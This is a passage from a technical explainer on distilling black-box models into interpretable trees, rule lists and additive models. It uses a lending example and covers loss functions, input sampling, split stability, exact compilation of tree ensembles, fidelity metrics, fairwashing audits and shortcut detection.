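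The lender can avoid this by labelling the loans out of fold. It divides its 10,000 loans into five groups and trains five copies of the black box, leaving out a different group each time. Each copy then labels only the 2,000 loans it wasn't trained on. A random forest needs no retraining, because each tree is trained on a random resample that omits about 37% of the loans. To label a loan, the lender averages only the trees that omitted it. A tabular foundation model also needs out-of-fold labelling, because its input rows would otherwise include the outcome of the loan being labelled.

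The five copies differ slightly from the model in service, so a lender that wants to change as few decisions as possible should query that model directly, on applications outside its training data.

### The distillation loss

Some owners of black boxes release only hard labels. In the loan example, these would not distinguish an estimated risk of 7% from one of 3%, since both mean "approve". The lender would also have to train a new student if it moved its limit from 10% to 5%. Soft labels are therefore usually better when available.

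For students that learn by adjusting numerical parameters, such as additive models, the usual loss follows Hinton and colleagues. For one applicant, let *v* be the teacher's log-odds of default, *u* the student's log-odds, and *y* the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The function *σ* turns log-odds into a probability. The cross-entropy *H*(*p*, *q*) = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*) is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The loss is

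$$\lambda\,H\bigl(y,\sigma(u)\bigr) + (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,H\bigl(\sigma(v/T),\,\sigma(u/T)\bigr)$$

The temperature *T* divides the log-odds before the comparison, which moves extreme probabilities towards 50%. At *T* = 2, an estimate of 3% becomes 15%, and one of 12% becomes 27%. The factor *T*² stops the soft labels from losing influence as *T* rises.

The temperature also determines which of the student's errors count most. The soft labels change the student's log-odds with a force of *T*[*σ*(*u*/*T*) − *σ*(*v*/*T*)]. At *T* = 1, this is the difference between the two probabilities, so its size is 0.25 if the teacher estimates 35% and the student 10%, but only 0.004 if the teacher estimates 0.1% and the student 0.5%. As *T* grows, the force approaches (*u* − *v*)/4, which has a size of about 0.4 in both cases.

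A lender that declines applicants whose predicted default risk is above 10% has little need to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, so it should keep the temperature *T* near 1. Higher temperatures are more useful when the teacher chooses among many answers, because the small probabilities then show which wrong answers are nearly right.

The weight *λ* sets how much the real outcomes count, and it must be 0 for applicants with no recorded outcome. At *T* = 1, minimizing the whole loss is equivalent to training on the blended target *λy* + (1 − *λ*)*σ*(*v*). If an applicant with an estimated risk of 7% defaulted, a weight of 0.2 gives a target of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.07, or 25.6%. Ordinary tree algorithms have no temperature setting, but they can fit blended targets by minimizing squared error.

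The best weight depends on how much data the student has. Take again the teacher that underestimates a group's 30% risk by 4 points, and suppose that its error is unrelated to the noise in the outcomes. For a leaf with *n* applicants, the blend with the smallest expected squared error has

$$\lambda = \frac{0.0016}{0.0016 + 0.21/n}$$

This gives a weight of 13% with 20 applicants and 88% with 1,000. A lender won't know its teacher's bias, so it should try several weights and compare the resulting students on held-out loans.

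### Fitting and pruning

Standard tree algorithms choose one split at a time, but a developer can also search for the best tree as a whole. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that developers can use existing programs for finding optimal trees, rule lists and decision sets for distillation by replacing the true labels with the teacher's outputs. Several studies cited there found that optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate than trees grown one split at a time, though these studies used true labels. Searching for a whole tree can be slow, so a 2025 method called SPLIT searches exactly for the upper levels and chooses one split at a time near the leaves.

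With unlimited queries, a tree algorithm can keep splitting on small differences in the teacher's output, so the developer has to limit the tree's size. One way is to grow an oversized tree and then repeatedly merge the two neighbouring leaves whose merger adds the least error, until the error on held-out loans starts to rise noticeably. Using real outcomes for this step lets the lender remove splits that only reproduce the teacher's mistakes. In an additive model, the equivalent step is to remove the flattest curves and pair terms.

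### Sampling new inputs as a tree grows

As a decision tree grows deeper, its nodes have fewer training examples. If each split halves the data, a node five splits down has only about 300 of 10,000 applications. But in distillation, the algorithm can generate new inputs for that node and have the teacher label them.

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN already worked this way. *X-TREPAN* (2015), which extends it, describes the steps. TREPAN always expands the node that will most improve the tree's fidelity. Before choosing a split, it checks whether the node has at least the number of examples set by the user. If the minimum is 1,000 and the node has 300, TREPAN queries the network 700 times.

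Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, draw a fresh sample at every node. They first describe the real inputs as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Cluster *j* contains a share *φ_j* of the inputs, and within it each feature varies independently along its own bell curve. The conditions on the path to a node confine each feature to an interval. If *p_ji* is the part of cluster *j*'s bell curve for feature *i* that lies inside the interval, the share of the node's inputs that belongs to cluster *j* is proportional to

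$$\phi_j \prod_i p_{ji}$$

The algorithm picks a cluster with these probabilities, draws each feature's value from the part of its bell curve inside the interval, and queries the black box. After repeating this *n* times, it chooses the split that best separates the black box's outputs.

Every draw lands in the right node, whereas Breiman and Shang's 1996 method draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the node. After five splits that each halve the distribution, it discards 31 of every 32 draws.

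Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those of CART, a standard algorithm that generates no new inputs, on 12 combinations of task and black box. Their trees had higher fidelity every time, although some of the differences were tiny. For classification tasks, they measured fidelity by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. When the black box was a random forest trained on a skin disease dataset, their tree scored 0.970 and CART's scored 0.967. For a forest trained on the smallest dataset, which had 97 prostate cancer patients, the scores were 0.900 and 0.818. The larger gap on the smallest dataset fits the idea that new inputs help most when real ones are scarce.

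Bastani and colleagues also prove that, as *n* grows, their tree converges to the one the same procedure would build with unlimited data. That tree isn't necessarily the best of its size, because the procedure chooses one split at a time. The tree is also only as useful as the black box it copies. Their main example was a forest that predicts diabetes risk, trained on 404 patients with 384 features each. The forest's F1 score against the true outcomes was only 0.24, so even an excellent copy of it would predict poorly.

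### Queries on inputs that never occur

Drawing features independently can produce impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old who has spent 15 years in her current job. The teacher still returns an estimate for her, but its training data included no such people, so the estimate is essentially arbitrary. A small student may then use one of its few splits to reproduce that estimate.

Suppose a quarter of the queries describe impossible applicants. Splitting on the debt ratio would raise agreement with the teacher by 2 percentage points on real applicants and would not change it on impossible ones. Splitting on age would raise it by 1 point on real applicants and 9 points on impossible ones. Across all queries, the debt ratio gains 1.5 points and age gains 3, so the algorithm chooses age, although the debt ratio would be twice as useful for real applicants.

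Keeping the artificial inputs close to real ones reduces the problem. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, start from real data, add random noise to the continuous features and flip each yes-or-no feature with 10% probability. Even small changes can create an impossible combination, so the developer should also reject inputs that break known rules, and remove any split that has no real applications on one side. Rare but possible applicants are worth including because they may become more common, though the teacher's estimates for them are likely to be less reliable. The developer should judge the student's fidelity on real applications, whatever inputs it was trained on.

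### When two runs give different trees

Artificial inputs are random, so distilling the same teacher twice can give two different trees. A different feature near the top of the tree can change every split below it. Bastani and colleagues measured this on the diabetes forest by extracting ten trees and counting how often corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 samples per split, 52% of the nodes matched, and with 20,000 samples 67% did. For Breiman and Shang's method, the figures were 22% and 25%.

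Instability is less harmful in a replacement than in a surrogate, because the lender fits the tree once and everyone then uses it. But a reader who takes the top split to be the most important cause of default may be misled, since a different sample could have produced a different split. If the lender later refits the tree, applicants could also get different reasons even though neither the teacher nor the borrowers have changed.

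In *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Lu and Lee (2025) consider a stable structure essential for an interpretable tree, so they generate enough queries to make each split stable. In an earlier version, they prove that the error in locating a split shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under the usual splitting criteria. Their hybrid trees, which have a few readable splits at the top, also reduce the number of splits that need to be stable.

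The proof treats the teacher's output as a function of only the feature being split, with the other features averaged out. In practice the other features vary from query to query and add noise, so a split may take longer to settle. Like Bastani and colleagues' theorem, the proof also assumes a single best split. This assumption matters more in practice, because trees are unstable mainly where two splits are almost equally good.

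Suppose that two candidate splits differ by 0.005 in their average gain per query, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 between queries. A 95% confidence interval for the average difference excludes zero when

$$n > \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.1}{0.005}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}540$$

This shows that the difference is unlikely to be noise in one sample. Zhou and colleagues set a stricter test, which is whether a second, independent sample would favour the same candidate. Both samples are noisy, so the variance doubles. For an observed difference *d* with standard deviation *σ*, they require

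$$n > \frac{2Z_\alpha^2\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where *Z_α* is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a different result. In the example, this gives about 2,165 queries. A difference half as large would take four times as many. If ten rival splits were all this close to the best one, each could have only a tenth of the 5%, and the requirement would rise to about 5,300. These are also the numbers needed at the node itself. Three halvings below the root, 2,165 queries at a node take about 17,300 from the whole distribution, unless the algorithm samples inside the node.

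Zhou and colleagues apply their formula to whole students, so the method also works when the student is a rule list or a formula. They generate many candidate students, group those with the same structure, and keep the best of each group. Two trees have the same structure if they use the same features in the same places, even if their thresholds differ. If the sample is too small to identify the best candidate reliably, the algorithm calculates a larger sample size and starts again, up to a maximum of 100,000 queries.

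They tested this with random forests trained on two breast cancer datasets, distilling each forest 100 times. The table shows the share of runs that gave the most common structure.

| Data and student | With 1,000 queries | With the stability test |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammograms, rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Mammograms, formula | 66% | 83% |
| Cell measurements, tree | 11% | 94% |
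| Cell measurements, rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Cell measurements, formula | 48% | 95% |

The trees for the cell measurements were probably so unstable at first because their main features included the radius, perimeter and area of the cell nuclei. Because these largely determine one another, many different trees approximate the forest almost equally well. For the mammogram rule lists, the structure that appeared in 94% of the runs had been only the third most common with 1,000 queries, so picking the most frequent result of several small runs would have given a different list.

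The students in these tests were small trees of at most three levels. Larger students have more alternatives with nearly the same fidelity and need more queries. The method also holds the teacher fixed, so it doesn't show whether a forest trained on different patients would lead to the same tree. A stable tree can still be a poor copy of the teacher. If two trees are so close that separating them takes 100,000 queries, the difference in fidelity hardly matters, and the lender can reasonably choose the one whose features are easier to verify.

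### Extracting a tree from inside a network

The methods above learn only from the teacher's outputs. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studies what a developer can gain by also using the teacher's internal workings. He defines PAC-distillation as follows. Given a teacher *f* and some sample inputs, an algorithm must find a student *g* such that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

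$$\Pr_x[g(x) \neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon$$

In distillation, the learning algorithm has access to the whole teacher, including its weights if it is a network, whereas in ordinary learning it has only labeled examples. The only unknown is which inputs occur in practice.

As a result, distillation can need surprisingly few sample inputs. Boix-Adserà calls distillation perfect if students of the chosen form can match every teacher of a given kind to any accuracy. When this holds and the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, the number of samples needed is at most

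$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

For 99% agreement with 95% confidence, that is 300 inputs, however complicated the teacher is. But the theorem doesn't account for computing time, and the lender doesn't meet its condition because a four-row tree can't match 600 trees arbitrarily closely. If the goal is only to find the best available student, Boix-Adserà proves that in some cases the number of samples must grow in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

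Computing time is the harder problem. Even if a network behaves exactly like a small decision tree, finding that tree from queries alone is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Boix-Adserà's algorithm is faster because it assumes the network's neurons encode the tree's intermediate steps in a simple way.

Each path from the root of a tree is a set of conditions *S*, such as "debt ratio above 40% and under two years in the job". Let AND*_S*(*x*) be 1 if input *x* meets all the conditions in *S* and 0 otherwise, and let *φ*(*x*) be the list of all the neurons' activations. The linear representation condition requires that for every path there are weights *w_S*, with a length of at most *τ*, such that

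$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \mathrm{AND}_S(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

In other words, a weighted sum of the activations shows whether an applicant has followed that path. The algorithm uses this in two phases:

1. It starts with the empty path and extends it by one condition at a time. For each extension, it fits a linear model to the activations to test whether they encode that combination of conditions. It drops combinations that fail, along with everything that would extend them.
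2. It combines the surviving paths into the tree that agrees with the network most often. It does this by dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems once and reuses the answers.

The search stays manageable because weights of limited length can represent only a limited number of such combinations. Boix-Adserà proves that, for independent yes-or-no features with both values equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the number of neurons, the size of the tree, *τ*, the size of the activations and 1/*ε*. For other input distributions, the time can also grow with 2 to the power of the tree's depth. This factor is only 32 for a tree five levels deep, but it rules out very deep trees.

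To test the algorithm, he generated five random trees for each depth from two to five, using 100 yes-or-no features. He trained a network on 100,000 examples from each tree, or a million for trees of depth five, and then tried to recover the tree from the network. When the algorithm kept the 200 most promising combinations at each level, it recovered all 15 trees of depth two to four almost perfectly. At depth five, it had to keep 1,000 combinations to do as well on four of the five trees, and its version of the fifth agreed with the original on 97% of inputs. That took about 540,000 linear fits, or 0.02% of what an exhaustive search would have required.

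These networks had learned their task from a small tree, so there was a tree to find. A network trained on real loans may not contain one, as Boix-Adserà acknowledges. He suggests applying the same approach to other readable forms that might suit real networks better. The lender would also need access to the network's activations, which a company that sells only its scores wouldn't provide.

### Compiling an ensemble into a single tree

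For tree ensembles, a developer can avoid approximation. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) converts a random forest into the smallest single tree that makes the same decision on every possible input. The method needs no sample inputs because the thresholds in the forest contain all the information.

They first collect every threshold that the forest uses. These thresholds divide the space of possible inputs into cells, and the forest gives the same answer everywhere inside a cell. With four features and nine thresholds for each, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 cells. Adjacent cells form larger rectangular regions, of which there are 55⁴, or about 9 million. The smallest possible depth *D* of a tree for a region *R* is

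$$D(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the forest gives one answer throughout } R\\ \displaystyle\min_{\text{splits}}\bigl[1+\max\bigl(D(R_{\text{left}}),\,D(R_{\text{right}})\bigr)\bigr] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm computes this value by dynamic programming, storing the result for each region it examines. It saves time by using the fact that part of a region never needs a deeper tree than the whole region. With small changes, the algorithm can minimise the number of leaves instead of the depth.

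Vidal and colleagues tested it on forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. The table gives the average number of leaves over ten runs.

| Dataset | Forest | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Exact tree, least depth | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| FICO credit | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| Pulsars | 43 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
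| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 451 | 22 |

On three of the datasets, the smallest exact tree had fewer leaves than the forest, and the tree for the pulsar dataset was small enough for a person to read. On the other three, the smallest exact tree had 3 to 15 times as many leaves as the forest.

Most of the excess comes from cells that contain no data. Vidal and colleagues give the example of pregnant male patients. The forest still makes predictions for such cells, and an exact copy has to reproduce them. Their pruning step removes every split that has no training examples on one side. The pruned tree agrees with the forest on all the training data but may differ on new cases. Accuracy barely changed, averaging 80.4% for the forests and 80.3% for the pruned trees. The largest loss was on the breast cancer data, where accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%.

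The forests in these tests were far smaller than the lender's 600 trees, and computing time grows exponentially with the number of features. Minimising the tree's depth took 39 seconds on the breast cancer data, and minimising its number of leaves took 23 minutes. A faster version of the algorithm doesn't guarantee the smallest tree but still guarantees an exact copy. It took 0.28 seconds on average, and its trees were about a fifth larger. It finished in under a minute on a dataset with 50 features. The copied tree may still be hard to read, and it gives only the forest's decisions, so a lender would lose the estimated risks. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) proposes rebuilding the ensemble as a tree whose splits can combine several features, although such splits are harder to read.

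More recent work shrinks the ensemble without turning it into a single tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2025 method by Emine and colleagues that removes trees from an ensemble and reweights the rest so that no decision changes. The method repeatedly searches for an input on which the smaller ensemble disagrees with the original, and adjusts the weights until it finds none. Two methods from 2026 can remove more trees because they require agreement only on plausible inputs. One of them also requires the original ensemble to be confident on those inputs. The smaller ensemble has fewer thresholds, so it might be easier to compile into one tree.

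## Testing whether the student can take over

Before the lender switches off its 600 trees, it has to find out which decisions the student would change and whether those changes are improvements. It should test the student on loans it didn't use for fitting or pruning, because a student chosen for its results on one set of loans will look better on that set than on new applications.

### The measures

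Agreement is the share of applications on which the teacher's and student's estimates of the applicant's risk lead to the same decision. When there are more than two possible answers, researchers measure top-1 agreement, which is how often both models rank the same answer first.

Agreement ignores how far apart the estimates are. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities themselves. For one applicant and a yes-or-no outcome, it is

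$$t\,\ln\frac{t}{s} + (1-t)\,\ln\frac{1-t}{1-s}$$

The divergence is zero when the estimates are equal and grows as they move apart. The lender averages it over all the test loans. Two applicants show how differently the measures can behave when the lender declines anyone above 10%:

| Teacher's estimate | Student's estimate | Decisions | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | both approve | 0.043 |
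| 9.9% | 10.1% | differ | 0.00002 |

A lender that only approves or declines applications should care more about whether the student makes the same decisions as the black-box model than about how close their risk estimates are. A lender that also sets interest rates by risk needs the estimates to be close too.

For teachers that predict a quantity, such as a cost, the usual measure is R² against the teacher's outputs:

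$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (t_i - s_i)^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t\,)^2}$$

where *t̄* is the teacher's average output. R² depends on how varied the test cases are. If the student is typically off by 2 points, its R² is 0.96 when the teacher's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, but 0.84 when they have a standard deviation of 5. A low R² within one group of applicants may therefore mean only that the group is uniform.

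For a replacement, the student's accuracy on true outcomes matters most, and measuring it does not require the teacher's predictions. The lender can use past outcomes to check the student's decisions on applicants it would refuse but the teacher approved. It has no such outcomes for applicants the student would approve but the teacher declined, so if there are many of them, loan officers should review a sample before the switch.

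### What a high average can hide

Suppose the teacher is right about 90% of loans and the student agrees with it on 95%. With a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree, so

$$\text{student's accuracy} = \text{teacher's accuracy} + a - b$$

where *a* is the share of loans on which only the student is right and *b* the share on which only the teacher is right. Together, *a* and *b* make up the 5% of disagreements. If the student corrects the teacher every time they differ, its accuracy is 95%. If it is wrong every time, its accuracy is 85%. If the disagreements have nothing to do with whether the teacher was right, nine in ten of them spoil a correct decision, and the student's accuracy is 86%.

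High agreement can also be trivial. If the teacher declines one applicant in ten, a student that approves everyone agrees with it 90% of the time. The lender should calculate agreement separately for the applicants the teacher declined.

The disagreements may also be concentrated in a small group. If the student and the original model disagree on 5% of applicants, and all of those applicants belong to a group that makes up a tenth of the total, such as the self-employed, the student changes half of that group's decisions.

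Perfect agreement on a test sample doesn't prove that the student will always match the black-box model. Suppose the two models agree on all of 3,000 randomly chosen loan applications. If they disagree at a rate *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The lender can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. With 200,000 applications a year, up to about 200 decisions could still change. The calculation holds only for applications like the ones in the test.

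### How closely students copied networks in 2021

Stanton and colleagues studied how well a student can copy its teacher in the most favourable setting, where both networks have exactly the same design. With LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images after distillation on hundreds of thousands of images.

Distillation worked much less well with ResNet-56, a deeper network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. Even with 50,000 extra synthetic images, the student agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80% of test images. When the teacher was a group of five such networks, agreement reached about 86% with the best of many training recipes.

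The student could have matched its teacher by having the same weights. Stanton and colleagues attributed the mismatch mainly to optimisation, meaning that training did not find weights that would have made the student a good copy. In a simplified test with a smaller network, the student matched only 79% of the teacher's answers on the images used to train it. Increasing the training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 raised this to 83%. The match reached almost 100% when the student's weights started three-eighths of the way from random values to the teacher's, but not when they started a quarter of the way.

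Stanton and colleagues also included a control that anyone reporting a fidelity score should use. Two accurate models agree on many cases even if neither has learned from the other. For example, two yes-or-no models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of cases. To separate this agreement from real copying, the researchers trained a second teacher independently, distilled a student from it in the same way, and measured how often that student agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed nearly as much as the first teacher's own student did.

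The lender can run a simple version of this control with the tree it already trained directly on outcomes. If the student agrees with the 600 trees on 94% of applications and the direct tree agrees with them on 92%, distillation accounts for only 2 percentage points of the agreement.

The training difficulty that Stanton and colleagues identified is less of a concern for readable students. An algorithm can search for the best small tree, and fitting an additive model is far easier than training a deep network. Readable students are usually limited by their simple form instead, an explanation that Stanton and colleagues could rule out in their experiments. A developer can tell which problem a student has by measuring its agreement with the teacher on the transfer set and on new inputs. Low agreement on both suggests that the form is too simple or the fit is poor. High agreement on only the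 transfer set suggests that the student was trained on too few queries.

### Whether closer copies predict better

In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, fidelity and accuracy sometimes moved in opposite directions. When teacher and student had the same design, more synthetic images made the student a closer copy but a less accurate classifier. The student had been more accurate than its teacher, and a perfect copy would only match the teacher. When the teacher was a group of networks, closer copies tended to be somewhat more accurate. The closest copy always had the best-calibrated probabilities, which would matter to a lender that prices loans by risk.

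Two studies from 2025 reach different conclusions about the link between a student's agreement with its teacher and its accuracy. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks, one on a teacher's outputs and one on the true labels, and varied how much of the teacher's training data each pair received. With a tenth of the data from the same 100-category photographs, the label-trained network was right 35% of the time, and distillation added 25 percentage points. With all the data, those figures were 74% and 2 points. Across datasets and sample sizes, the more a student's agreement with the teacher exceeded its label-trained twin's, the more accuracy it gained. No student matched its teacher completely.

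Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found no link between copying the teacher more closely and performing better. Distillation improved the smallest models by up to 10% on average. But on four of six sets of mathematics problems, students' results had no statistically significant correlation with how often they gave the teacher's answer, and on the other two the correlation was negative. Students that did well did not reliably reproduce their teachers' reasoning steps. These correlations mix students of different sizes with different teachers and training methods, so they do not isolate the effect of copying more closely.

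The equation for the student's accuracy explains both results. Agreeing more with the teacher helps when the teacher is right on the cases where the student would otherwise have differed. Lanzillotta and colleagues' teachers were usually right on those cases because they had learned from many images that the students never received. A lender is in a similar position if its teacher is a foundation model or learned from a much larger set of loans than the student did. If teacher and student learned from the same 10,000 loans, extra fidelity helps less. Either way, the lender can check the loans on which the models differ and count how often each was right.

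### The same outputs from different features

Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that two models can agree on every case in the data without sharing a feature. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, found a similar case in a published model. Their tool, Trustee, extracts decision trees from classifiers of internet traffic. They applied it to a neural network that reads the first 784 bytes of each connection to detect whether the traffic comes from a virtual private network (VPN). A tree with three splits, each on one byte, reproduced all of the neural network's decisions on the test data.

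Jacobs and colleagues then overwrote those three bytes in the VPN samples with values typical of other traffic. The tree's rules would now misclassify all of these samples, but the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell only when they altered many more bytes, dropping to 0.856 with 32 bytes altered, 0.734 with 64, and 0.398 with 128. The network could evidently use other bytes that carried the same information.

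An engineer who used the tree as a surrogate explanation would therefore wrongly expect the network to fail when those three bytes changed. If the tree replaced the network, it would describe its own decisions correctly. A student distilled from a power-grid controller also used different features from its teacher, but this difference alone does not disqualify a replacement.

The difference still matters for a replacement if the features stop being correlated. For example, the lender's tree leaves out income, so if the lender starts to attract low-income applicants with little debt, the tree may treat them very differently than the 600 trees would. To find such cases in advance, the lender can change one feature at a time in the test applications and compare how the two models' predictions change. The teacher's response isn't necessarily the better one, so the lender has to judge between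 them.

### Fairwashing

Many surrogates can have high fidelity to the same black box, so a dishonest company can choose the one that looks best. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values. In their main scenario, a company that fears an audit keeps using an unfair black box but shows the auditor a fairer surrogate.

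They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. A surrogate can reduce this gap by changing very few of the teacher's decisions. Suppose half of the lender's applicants are women, and the teacher approves 80% of men and 67% of women. A surrogate that approves 76.5% of men and 70.5% of women cuts the gap from 13 points to 6 and can still agree with the teacher on 96.5% of applications. If only a fifth of the applicants were women, the surrogate could cut the gap as much by changing 1.4% of the decisions.

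Aïvodji and colleagues automated the search with a modified version of CORELS, the rule-list algorithm. For a list of *K* rules, it minimises

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

where disagreement is the share of cases on which the list differs from the black box. A higher *β* favours lists that look fairer, and a higher *λ* favours shorter ones. They generated 50 lists for each of 12 settings, discarded those with more than half of the black box's unfairness, and kept the one with the highest fidelity. The black boxes were random forests that predicted high income and reoffending.

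| Prediction | Unfairness of black box | Unfairness of surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (men and women) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending (white and Black defendants) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

A standard auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature of the income model but the least important feature of its surrogate. The method could also produce a separate excuse for each person. It found a rule list for each of the 2,634 women who had received an unfavourable income prediction and whose similar cases showed a gap between men and women. Each list gave the same prediction as the model and showed no gap.

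A fidelity of 74.8% might make an auditor suspicious, but later attacks achieved higher fidelity. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, built surrogates for four datasets that had less than half of the black box's unfairness, with fidelity above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90%. The surrogates' fidelity and apparent fairness usually changed little on people the company had not seen, so testing on such people would often fail to expose them. Waiting for the company to update its model would not reliably expose them either. For example, one surrogate that agreed with a neural network on 95% of cases agreed with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%.

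Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating how fair and how unfair a surrogate can be at a given fidelity. If the range is wide, a fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence about the black box. The range shows how easily a company could deceive an auditor, but not whether it has done so.

When a company replaces its black box with the student, the model it shows people is also the model it uses. If the company runs the fairer rule list, the reduction in unfairness is real, and the search that found the list becomes a way to train a fairer student. The company then has to show that the list makes good decisions. The list for reoffending would change a quarter of the black box's predictions, so nobody should adopt it without testing it against actual outcomes.

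An auditor can check whether a company uses its published rules by recomputing past decisions, often with only a small sample. If the company secretly keeps a black box that agrees with the rules on 90.8% of cases, the chance that 50 randomly chosen decisions all match is 0.908⁵⁰, or less than 1%. If the black box agrees on 99% of cases, the auditor needs about 300 decisions for a 95% chance of finding a mismatch. The auditor also needs genuine records and must examine any steps outside the model, since staff could use overrides to restore the old pattern of decisions.

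### Shortcuts that only a reader would notice

A student can do well on every measure and still be useless, if the test data have the same fault as the training data. Jacobs and colleagues built Trustee to find such faults in network-security models. It works in three steps:

1. It fits a tree to the black box's outputs on a random sample of the training data, adds the cases on which the two disagree to the data for later trees, and repeats this, for example 50 times. It keeps the tree with the highest fidelity.
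2. It prunes that tree to the few branches that cover the most cases, such as the top ten.
3. It repeats both steps, for example ten times, and returns the tree that agrees most with the others.

An expert then reads the tree. The VPN detector's tree was suspicious because it used only three bytes, which should not be enough to recognise VPN traffic. When Jacobs and colleagues looked up what the bytes meant, they found that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the other recordings had, so the same byte position held different information in the two classes. Byte 49, for example, identified the transmission protocol in most VPN samples but was part of a device's hardware address in the others. The tree had learned to distinguish two recording formats, so it would have been useless for detecting VPN traffic, even though its decisions could be explained exactly.

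Another model was a random forest that detected several kinds of attack, including Heartbleed, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending back private data from its memory. The full extracted tree had 899 nodes, but its three largest branches were enough to show that a single feature, the size of the server's largest packet, separated all the Heartbleed attacks from everything else. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because the attacker in the recorded traffic had never closed the connection between messages. The researchers then generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool and packet sizes, but closed the connection each time. The forest, which had a perfect score for Heartbleed on the original data, detected none of them.

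The packets in the new attacks were about as large as before, so the tree's first rule alone would not have predicted this failure. The researchers found it by removing the main feature, checking what replaced it, and asking how the data was produced. In a third model, with 4,480 features, they kept removing prominent features until only one field of the packet header remained, and the retrained model still scored 0.990. When so many different features work almost perfectly, the cause is probably how the data was collected.

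Fixing the data can remove such shortcuts. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) used Trustee's trees to guide successive rounds of data collection. Four different black boxes all produced trees with the same top splits, which suggested that the problem lay in the data rather than in any one model. LIME and SHAP gave hints of the same shortcut but were not conclusive on their own. After two rounds of corrections, the trees contained no obvious shortcuts.

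These faults may be common. Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, who include Trustee's developers, examined nine published networking models from eight papers, all with near-perfect scores. *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (January 2025) reports that none of the nine was credible, which would require a model to work outside its original setting and make decisions that people understand. The team traced every failure to the training data. They chose the papers informally, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field. Jacobs and colleagues warn that a tree without visible faults does not prove that the black box is sound.

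### An acceptance checklist

Before it runs the tests, the lender should write down what the student must achieve, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. It should first compare the student's accuracy on outcomes with that of the teacher and the direct tree. Four more checks cover what that comparison can miss. These checks concern present-day applicants, so the lender will also have to monitor the student once it is in use.

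1. Check subgroups. The lender should calculate agreement and accuracy separately for groups such as the self-employed, first-time borrowers, and men and women. With 200 people in a group, an agreement of 95% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and reducing that to 1 point takes about 1,800 people. The lender can also fit a small tree that predicts where the student and teacher disagree, which may reveal a group that nobody had thought to check.

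2. Check rare and costly cases. If a default costs $10,000 and turning away a good borrower costs $1,000, a student that makes 50 more wrong refusals and 10 fewer wrong approvals makes 40 more errors but saves $50,000. Rare cases need their own test set. One random quarter of the attack data contained only three Heartbleed samples. A detector that catches three out of three could still miss more than 60% of such attacks, because even with a true detection rate of 37% it would have a 5% chance of catching all three.

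3. Check inputs outside the training range. The lender's four-row tree estimates a 7% risk for anyone with at most one missed payment, a debt ratio above 40% and two or more years in the job. It would therefore approve an applicant whose debt payments are three times her income. Comparing the student with the teacher is little help here, because the teacher has not learned from such cases either. The lender should try extreme and missing values, decide what the right answer would be, and add a limit or send those applications to a person. For some controllers, developers can go further and prove that the student behaves safely over a whole range of inputs.

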